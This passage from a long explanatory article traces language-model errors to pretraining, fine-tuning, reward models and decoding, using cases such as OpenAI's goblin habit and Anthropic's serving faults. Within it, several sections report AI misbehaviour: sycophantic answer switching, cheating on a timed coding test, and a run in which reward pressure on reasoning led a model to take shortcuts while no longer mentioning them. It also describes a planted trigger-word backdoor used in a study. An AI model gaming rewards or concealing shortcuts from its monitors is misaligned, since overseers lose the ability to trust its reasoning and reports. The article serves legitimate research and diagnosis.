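In this finer version, K-means grouped the models by their pretraining with only two exceptions, without using any information about how they were trained. An error pattern can therefore help identify the pretrained model that a fine-tuned model came from. However, the researchers could interpret the groups only because they had made the models themselves, and they needed the swap to show that models with the same pretraining still made similar errors when the instruction data changed.

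Random seeds also affected the results. For some biases, changing only the seed moved the score from near zero to much higher. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated at 0.49 with those of the released OLMo model and at 0.59 with those of the released T5. Anyone who compares single copies of two models may therefore mistake random variation between training runs for an effect of pretraining or fine-tuning.

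The study's design probably biased the results somewhat towards pretraining. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. A full fine-tuning run might change a model more. But when they examined versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned on the Tulu-2 or ShareGPT datasets, these too grouped by pretrained model.

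OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" in this experiment means everything fixed before fine-tuning began. Another limit is that the models were small by current standards, and the researchers' own training included no reinforcement learning.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, filled some of these gaps for social stereotypes. They examined more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training, including during reinforcement learning. Their tests pair sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and record which one the model gives a higher probability. The tests work on base models because they don't require the model to follow instructions.

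In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with small shifts in some types of bias. The preference was present before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot have introduced it.

OLMo 2's pretraining text is public, unlike GPT-4's, so the researchers could also measure how much more often the words of each stereotype occur together in a sample of the text than the words of its opposite. Sentence pairs with a larger difference tended to produce a stronger preference in the model. The correlation was absent before training and significant from step 2,000 onwards.

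The researchers then compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Overall bias scores changed little, but mixing two collections of text could have unexpected effects. Models trained on just one of the collections scored 60.97% and 61.92% on a stereotype test, while a model trained on both scored 63.49%. The random seed also affected results. Across ten seeds, the overall score on another test varied by 3.94 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. Variation between seeds may therefore grow as an auditor divides a profile into finer categories.

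### Following a behaviour through several stages

Some errors change much more during fine-tuning than stereotypes do. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a question, a tuned model will often switch from a correct answer to B. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) followed one family of models through training. On questions the model could answer correctly, the rate of such switches rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

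A jump like this doesn't necessarily mean that the fine-tuning data taught the model to agree with people. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found that the format of the test can change the result. Four of the six base models they compared hardly ever answered correctly when the question came in chat format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. In plain text, which both base and fine-tuned models can read, the base models switched often. The chat format made fine-tuning appear to increase switching in four models, but in three of them the increase disappeared or reversed in plain text.

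The researchers also fine-tuned a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 200 ordinary assistant replies, none of which contained a hint towards a wrong answer. In chat format, the model then switched answers at least as often as one trained on a standard mixture of 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code had about the same effect. Removing flattering replies from the fine-tuning set would therefore not have prevented the behaviour, though skipping fine-tuning would have reduced it in chat format.

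The final stage of reinforcement learning made hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between copies of a model from before and after this stage. These patterns determine which earlier words a model draws on as it processes a text. Swapping them in six middle layers moved each copy 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility to hints. But Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 was less susceptible than a version other developers made from the same base model, so the effect of later training depends on how developers do it.

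In this case, pretraining supplied the mechanism, fine-tuning made it active in conversation, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. No single stage caused the switches, and they look the same at every stage.

An error that began in one model's fine-tuning could also become a pretraining error in its successor, if developers use the earlier model to filter or write the successor's pretraining data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier tuned models in both ways.

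### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Swapping stages requires new training runs. Zhang and colleagues, who defined a stage's effect as the difference its updates make to the final model's score, devised a way to estimate that effect from the records of a single run. They call the estimate the accountability attribution score. For a stage S that consists of many training steps t, it is

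score(S) = Σ ∇γ(x, θ) · Eₜ

Here θ stands for the final weights, γ(x, θ) measures the model's performance on an example x, and ∇γ shows how γ would respond to a small change in each weight. Eₜ is an estimate of how much step t changed the final weights. The calculation starts with the change made at step t and accounts for how each later step enlarged, shrank or redirected it. A positive total means the stage improved performance on x. Eₜ doesn't depend on the example, so an investigator can calculate it once and reuse it to study many errors.

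Because the method ignores higher-order effects, the researchers derived a limit on its error:

error ≤ ½ L D² exp(2ηΛn)

D is the size of the changes the stage made at the time, n is the number of training steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, and η is the largest step size. L and Λ describe how curved and how unstable the training process is. The exponential term makes the guarantee weakest for pretraining. Doubling D also quadruples the limit, so a stage that changes the weights a lot is harder to assess whenever it occurs in training.

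The method also needs the gradients and internal state of the training program from every step. Developers would have to save these during training, and an outside auditor with only query access could not reconstruct them. The derivation covers only stochastic gradient descent with momentum, but developers train most large language models with other update rules.

In one test, the researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits but left out every 4. They inserted a single 4 at one step, and the method gave that step a high positive score for recognising 4s. It gave negative scores to steps with wrongly labelled digits. Across such tests, its estimates correlated at about 0.95 with the results of retraining the network without the stage in question.

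Another test used Gemma 3, a language model that the researchers fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Such models can learn to associate toxicity with any mention of race, religion or gender. The researchers divided training into ten stages and gave each a score estimating how much it had taught the model about these mentions. When they retrained the model without the three highest-scoring stages, it relied less on the mentions. When they instead left out the two stages with negative scores, it relied on the mentions more.

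Google had already pretrained Gemma 3, so all ten stages belonged to fine-tuning. This part of the evidence shows that the method can tell one part of fine-tuning from another. Zhang and colleagues describe its use on large-scale models as an open question. When they scattered deliberately harmful examples evenly through an image classifier's training, the method also became worse at identifying the responsible batches, because every batch contained some.

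Measuring exactly how one training example affected a model is difficult. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes two pretraining runs that were identical except for one row in one batch. The weights had to match bit for bit up to the step where the runs diverged, and everything after that had to be deterministic. Fifty steps later, the model that had seen the extra passage predicted it better than the other model did, for all eight seeds. Nobody can repeat this comparison for each of the billions of examples in a training set.

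### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning a model on accurate data can make it less accurate. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some about facts it had not learned in pretraining. Training on these facts made the model state more falsehoods about other things, as *Stick to What You Know* (2026) recounts. Later studies found the same effect in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

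*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) repeated the experiment with a control. The researchers mixed known and unknown facts in the fine-tuning set and kept a third group aside for testing. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the third group reached 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, this accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the training without the unknown facts, accuracy on the third group stayed level.

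This intervention changed only one part of the fine-tuning data, so it is good evidence that the new facts caused the decline. But whether a fact is new depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so the same examples should do little harm to a model whose pretraining had covered them. The decline therefore results from the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning, and changing either could prevent it.

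Errors caused by fine-tuning look much like those caused by gaps in pretraining. Suppose the shop's assistant gives the wrong birthday for the company's founder. The pretraining text may have mentioned the date too rarely, or the model may have given the right date until the shop fine-tuned it on hundreds of new product names. In a taxonomy of errors, the answer would count as an invented fact either way. The shop could ask the base model the same question several times. If the base model reliably gave the right date, that would suggest fine-tuning caused the error.

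The content of the wrong answers might also provide a clue. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly taught answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. An assistant that had just learned the new product names might therefore mention them when answering unrelated questions. Anyone who knew the fine-tuning data could look for these errors without changing the model, although not finding any would prove little.

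### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, possibly because they all trained on internet text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which two models were both wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. For 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

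On the larger set of models, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even across companies and architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking them. Errors this similar strongly suggest a common origin.

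If two models from the same company make the same error, it could come from either pretraining or fine-tuning, because the models are likely to share both. Companies may also fine-tune models on other models' outputs, which would spread errors without shared pretraining text (reused outputs played a part in the goblin case). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. He lists overlapping training text, similar reinforcement learning and similar architectures as possible reasons, but leaves open which is right.

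The questions can also produce agreement. Test writers try to make wrong options plausible. Suppose that, on every question, one of the three wrong options attracts 75% of wrong answers and the others 12.5% each. Two models that err independently will then choose the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.59, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed. The random rate of one third is a poor guide to how often unrelated models would agree.

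*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and attributes much of this agreement to attractive wrong options. Errors in the official answers could also explain it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose listed answer is B, but all four models answered D. The models may share a misconception, or the listed answer may be wrong.

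Evidence from questions without answer options is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.827, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. The questions had no options, so attractive options cannot explain the correlation, and removing suspect answers from the key made little difference. But if shared training were the main cause, one would expect models from the same family to be more alike, and they were not distinguishably more alike than others.

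A study from July 2026 shows how easily the way a test is run can imitate shared ignorance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, started from the idea that questions which depend on the same missing knowledge should be right or wrong together. He put the results in a table of right and wrong answers and calculated the correlations between questions. The largest eigenvalue of these correlations measures how strongly the most closely linked questions vary together. For unrelated questions, it should stay below roughly

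λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²

where γ is the number of questions divided by the number of times the model answered them. With 173 questions and 100 attempts at each, the threshold is 5.36.

Ali first had single models answer the same questions repeatedly. A model's knowledge does not change between attempts, so it cannot make two questions succeed or fail together. He found no such links in any of the 12 runs with independent random numbers. Links did appear when every question in an attempt used the same random seed or worked examples in the prompt. An analyst who saw only the table might have mistaken these links for gaps in the training data.

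Ali then compared 24 models on 500 questions. After allowing for differences in overall ability, he found that the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. The extreme case was Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time and so seemed to know the answer whenever the correct option was A. To separate letter preference from knowledge, Ali reordered the options so that each correct answer appeared once under every letter. A gap in knowledge should stay with the question when the options move, but this pattern followed the letter. Its correlation with the letter was between 0.60 and 0.64, and with the question between −0.06 and 0.16.

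When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions, a model that guessed with a fixed letter preference had at most a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. Only a weak pattern remained, at the edge of statistical significance, and it disappeared when he kept just one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

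Kim and colleagues counted how often models chose the same wrong option, whereas Ali analysed which questions models got wrong, so his result does not refute theirs. His models were also mostly small. But a preference for particular answer letters would also raise the agreement rate, so the 60% figure probably overstates how many misconceptions models share. Ali did not test whether closely related models failed on the same questions because of gaps in their shared training data. Testing this would require adding the missing material to one model's training data and asking it the questions again.

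## Errors that come from the reward model

If a reward model slightly overrates answers with an irrelevant feature, such as a compliment or a bulleted list, a model trained against it will overuse that feature.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point. Under such a limit, the model that training aims for has a simple form, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues set out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026):

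P(answer | question) ∝ P₀(answer | question) × exp(R / β)

P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives the answer, R is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Because the score is in the exponent, a small advantage in score can multiply the odds of an answer many times.

Suppose the shop's assistant compliments the customer in 1% of its replies, and the reward model gives a reply a slightly higher score if it contains a compliment. With β = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

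| Extra score for a compliment | Increase in the odds | Replies with a compliment after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 0.3 | 20 times | 17% |
| 0.5 | 148 times | 60% |

If scores normally vary by several points from one reply to the next, nobody reading them would notice an extra 0.5.

The effect also depends on the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. It shows that training initially increases this agreement if, among the starting model's own answers, the agreeing ones score higher on average than the others. Such gaps were common in the paper's experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. The same reward model could therefore make one model more sycophantic and leave another largely unchanged.

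A flaw in the reward model should make the language model overuse some style across many subjects. Later checkpoints should overuse it more than earlier ones, because each training step moves the model only part of the way towards the behaviour that the reward model favours. A fact missing from the pretraining text would instead cause errors on one subject, whatever the style.

A habit that grows during reinforcement learning may have begun earlier, because the formula can only multiply what the starting model already does. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before revising their work. When a base model lacked this habit, reinforcement learning alone made the model more accurate but did not teach it to write "Wait". The habit came from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, or from training on examples of reasoning.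 Reinforcement learning then changed how often the word appeared and in what form.

Errors caused by rewards can also look like damage. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small model wrote stories and learned from its own checks of them. Its repetition score (lower is better) rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and strings of symbols appeared in the middle of sentences. In the invented example with three sources, garbled text was mainly a sign of a decoding fault, so an engineer who used that signature here would probably blame decoding by mistake.

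### Where the goblins came from

GPT models' mentions of goblins are the best-documented case of a habit caused by rewards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the cause over about five months.

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its outputs for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The cause was not clear from these figures, and the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

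The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The rate per response, compared with all other traffic, was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as high.

OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up a trend from the internet, mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly. That is a good argument against a general trend, but it leaves several explanations. The Nerdy personality came with a system prompt, standing instructions that the scaffold adds to each conversation, which included "playful use of language". OpenAI had also used a special reward to train the model in that personality. Either the prompt or the reward could have concentrated the goblins there, and so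 could the users, if people who choose a nerdy assistant talk more about fantasy games. The argument doesn't fully rule out pretraining either, because a model that had learned to associate nerdiness with goblins might mention them mainly when told to be nerdy.

To narrow these down, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from its training records that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences between users' questions can't explain this, because the task was the same. The system prompt can't explain it either, because although it may affect how often the words appear, it does not determine which of two finished outputs scores higher.

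OpenAI also tracked the words during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality. The prompt can't have caused the rise in samples written without it, so training must have changed the model itself.

An equal proportional rise also explains how the habit could spread while remaining concentrated under the Nerdy prompt. If training makes goblins ten times as common everywhere, a rate of 5% under that prompt becomes 50%, and a rate of 0.05% elsewhere becomes 0.5%. The first rate is still 100 times the second, so someone looking only at the ratio would miss the spread.

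### How the source moved

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI describes how this created a feedback loop. Playful outputs earned higher rewards, and some of them contained the names of creatures, so the model produced more outputs with those names. Some of these outputs then went into the fine-tuning data, which made the names even more likely. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and an unusual number mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

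Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and recommends comparing a model's prose with other writing that has a similar purpose and audience. Without such a baseline, uses of "frog" prompted by questions about pond life would be counted as evidence of a fault.

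OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the personality's prompt therefore could not fix GPT-5.5, whose fine-tuning data had become a separate possible source. The reward may also still have contributed, since GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI later removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Making both repairs was sensible, but it won't show how much each source contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed one training run without the reward and another without the contaminated examples.

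In the meantime, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention the creatures. The easiest fix was in the scaffold, although the behavior had begun with a reward.

OpenAI used the pattern of errors to find the right part of its system, but only the training records showed that the reward gave higher scores to mentions of goblins. An outsider could have noticed that the model mentioned goblins too often, especially in one personality, but could not have told whether a playful prompt or a faulty reward was the cause.

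### Testing a reward model with edited answers

Outputs that mention goblins are probably livelier in other ways too, so the reward in OpenAI's comparison may have favoured the liveliness rather than the word. Changing only one feature of an answer and scoring it again would test this.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For example, the sycophantic edit of an answer about the benefits of exercise began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

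A language model made the edits, and rewriting an answer can change more than the intended feature. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. They also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority view.

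Skew is how often the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its preference differs from the human majority's. The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but their miscalibration for structure was only about 15%, because people mostly preferred it too. For vagueness and jargon, miscalibration was above 50%. A strong preference is therefore not necessarily a defect, and someone who measured only skew would have picked the wrong feature as the worst.

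All four reward models had learned from the same collection of human preferences, so the researchers looked there for the source of the biases. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. These imbalances are modest, especially the second, but the reward models relied on the features much more than people did. On the edited pairs, the average correlation between a feature and preference was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

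This correlation does not show that the imbalance in the data caused the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues also added pairs whose edited version was marked as worse and trained the reward models further. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. Preference data can evidently reduce these biases, though most of the disagreement with people remained. Removing the original imbalance and training again would test more directly where the biases came from.

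Edited pairs can only test for features that somebody has thought of, and nobody would have thought of goblins. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes a way to search for failures without naming a feature first. The search starts with a language model that reliably writes good answers. At each step, it picks a next token from the model's most probable ones, choosing one that keeps the reward model's score low and the text fluent. This produces a good answer that the reward model scores badly. A similar search, starting from a model that writes bad answers, finds bad answers with high scores. Random changes and a list of likely features also found bad answers that scored too high, but not good answers that scored too low. The search needs direct access to the reward model, which few people outside the company that trained it have.

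### When correcting one bias produces another

Long answers are the best-known sign of a faulty reward, and developers have tried hard to correct the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they wrote an incorrect answer and two correct ones, one concise (171 words on average) and one wordy (477 words). An unbiased reward model would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy.

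Fein and colleagues examined five reward models. An older one favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The newer models' developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can reverse the bias. A reward model can therefore cause answers that are too long or too short, depending on its age.

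The researchers also found that all five reward models penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by an average of 22.6%. Training with such a reward model would encourage confident wrong answers, like the refund deadline in the first example, even on subjects where the language model is unsure.

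Lamparth and colleagues showed that correcting length can make overconfidence worse. They trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward model's score:

new score = old score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The runs used three values of λ, the weight of the length penalty (0, 4 and 8), with four random seeds for each. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Confidence and accuracy did not change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty must have caused the change. This may be because expressions of doubt make an answer longer. At λ = 8, an eight-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.64 points.

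In reward bias substitution, developers suppress one of a reward model's irrelevant preferences and training makes more use of the others, because these preferences tend to be correlated. Someone tracking the error profile would see the share of rambling answers fall and the share of overconfident ones rise, and might conclude that the first fault was gone and a second had appeared elsewhere. In the equation q = S w, the reward model's column of S has changed, so an engineer who still used the signature measured before the correction would attribute the new errors to some other source.

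Developers normally test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because a model trained with the corrected reward will write different answers from those in the set. Developers can tell these outcomes apart by training a model with the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to choose among many samples, and then measuring several features of the output. The researchers examined 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

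### Training that hid the symptom

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning a fault it still has. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the model's written reasoning before answering affected its reward. Google studied how this affected reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

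During training, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, measured by the frequency of related terms in its reasoning. Features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An auditor who searched the reasoning for talk of cheating would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. The 61% figure also overstates how much the model concealed, because it counts words. The share of shortcuts that the model acknowledged fell from 88.8% to 63.6%.

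Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward was calculated without the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This comparison is the evidence that pressure on the reasoning suppressed these mentions. Without it, the fall could have been explained by a change in how the model wrote.

Reward hacking may not come from reinforcement learning, although the term implies that it does. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash the usual Gemini fine-tuning and no later training. In one test, the models had to speed up a program timed by a fixed script, and the researchers counted how often they cheated. On this and a range of other safety tests, the fine-tuned models scored much like the released versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this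 and warns that it may not hold for other companies' models. Fine-tuning data can also contain outputs from earlier models that learned from rewards, as GPT-5.5's did, so a reward could still be an indirect cause.

### Finding the outputs that taught a habit

Developers who suspect that reinforcement learning caused an unwanted behaviour may want to know which of the model's training outputs contributed to it. Several methods are meant to identify these outputs by comparing gradients. An output's gradient is the change to the model's weights that would make that output more probable. If it points in a similar direction to the gradient of the unwanted behaviour, the output may have contributed to that behaviour.

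Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested such methods on a behaviour with a known cause. Using his evaluation software, BehaviorTrace, he trained a small Qwen model to reply with "QZXBT" when a prompt contained the made-up word "frobnitz". He first fine-tuned the model on ten examples to give it a slight tendency to do so. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, he gave a large bonus to some of the outputs that contained "QZXBT". The test was whether the methods could identify the outputs that had received the bonus.

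In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, Nautiyal had confirmed the cause by retraining without the outputs that had received the bonus. This reduced the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while leaving out the same number of other outputs made no difference in any of them.

The gradient methods did about as well as simply ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, which uses no information about the behaviour. The methods found the right outputs more than four times as often as chance, and the simple ranking did so 4.2 to 4.5 times as often. The training algorithm generates several outputs for each task and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing if all the scores are equal. The bonus created differences, and differences create large gradients. The methods had therefore found the steps at which the model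 was learning something, which is much less useful than finding the outputs that taught it the habit. Among the steps where the model was learning, every method was close to chance.

Nautiyal then generated new outputs from a saved copy of each model. After controlling for fluency, he measured how well the habit could be identified from an individual output's gradient, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

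| Run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

The runs differed only in their random seeds, yet direction was useless in the first and size was nearly useless in the second, so a developer who did the analysis once could have reached either conclusion. Even within the second run, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526 on a new batch of outputs. The habit also varied in frequency, appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

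One result did hold in all three runs. Nautiyal found that the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone matched the gradient of the behaviour, as long as he measured the behaviour at the points in the model's replies where the habit occurred. In the gradient of a whole output, the other tokens obscure the few that matter. Methods that examine single tokens may therefore do better, although he tested this on only one small model and one trigger word.

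Natural habits are likely to be harder to trace than this planted one, which had a concentrated cause and involved an unmistakable word. OpenAI could search its data for goblins and filter them out, but Nautiyal cites a finding that sycophancy is so widespread in preference data that filtering it out means discarding much of the data.

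## Errors that come from decoding and serving

Decoding and serving are much easier to test than a training stage, since an engineer can change the decoder's settings or move the model to another machine without changing the weights. It is harder to know when to run the test, because their faults can produce anything from stray Thai characters to answers that are slightly worse than usual.

### How a decoder chooses a token

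Suppose the shop's assistant has written "You can claim a refund within", and the model puts all its probability on four possible next tokens. Three common settings affect which one the decoder picks.

Temperature (T) reshapes the probabilities:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly. At zero, the decoder takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. After either cut, the decoder scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1.

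| Next token | Model's probability | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | "30" wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| blue | 0.02 | <0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

At a temperature of 2, one customer in twelve gets a reply that says "blue" where the number of days for a refund should be. Top-p sampling excludes such unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, includes a sample generated without excluding any tokens. It contains the made-up word "umidauda", apparently the name of a bird species.

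The last column shows a decoder with a bug that drops the most probable token. Two customers in three now read "90", and the sentence is as fluent as before. At temperature zero, every customer reads "90". An engineer who asked the question twenty times would get the same wrong number each time and might well conclude that the model had learned the wrong deadline. Answers that vary may be a sign of random sampling, but a decoder bug can also produce the same wrong answer every time.

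### Repetition loops

Choosing the most likely text can make a model repeat itself, and the 2019 paper showed that this repetition can become an endless loop. Random sampling used to be the usual fix.

Loops came back with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open models. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and raising the temperature removed most of the loops. Loops that disappear at a higher temperature can still come from the model. Under the same greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%, so the difference must come from the models. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the small model had learned its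 teacher's reasoning imperfectly and that a higher temperature is only a stopgap. Even without loops, the small model's answers stayed longer than its teacher's.

Leading commercial models seldom loop on ordinary problems. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no loops from Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 edition of the same competition. On 700 tasks designed to cause loops, such as long division to many digits, looping rates were between 4.7% and 7.4%.

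Some newer open models loop even with random sampling, and in Google's Gemma 4 this textbook decoding symptom had its source in the weights. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest version of Gemma 4 to list the 88 constellations, and it looped in seven of eight attempts. One list gave Volans for 41 of its 88 entries. Rewording the prompt, switching to different serving software and most changes to the sampling settings did not stop the loops. Editing a small number of the models' internal components reduced them from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts across four versions of Gemma 4, on prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits.

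A repetition penalty, the obvious repair in the decoder, also caused new errors. It makes tokens less probable once they have appeared. At a high setting, it spoiled 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, because code has to reuse tokens. The model began to write `writable!`, a command that does not exist, after the penalty had made the correct `writeln!` less likely.

### Three faults in one month

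In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to three separate faults in how the company ran its models. All three were active for about a week.

| Fault | Start | Models | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Mainly Anthropic's own service; rare at Amazon and Google |
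| Unsuitable tokens given high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service only |
| Most probable token sometimes dropped | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Anthropic's own service only |

In the first, some short requests went to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

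The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious syntax errors into code.

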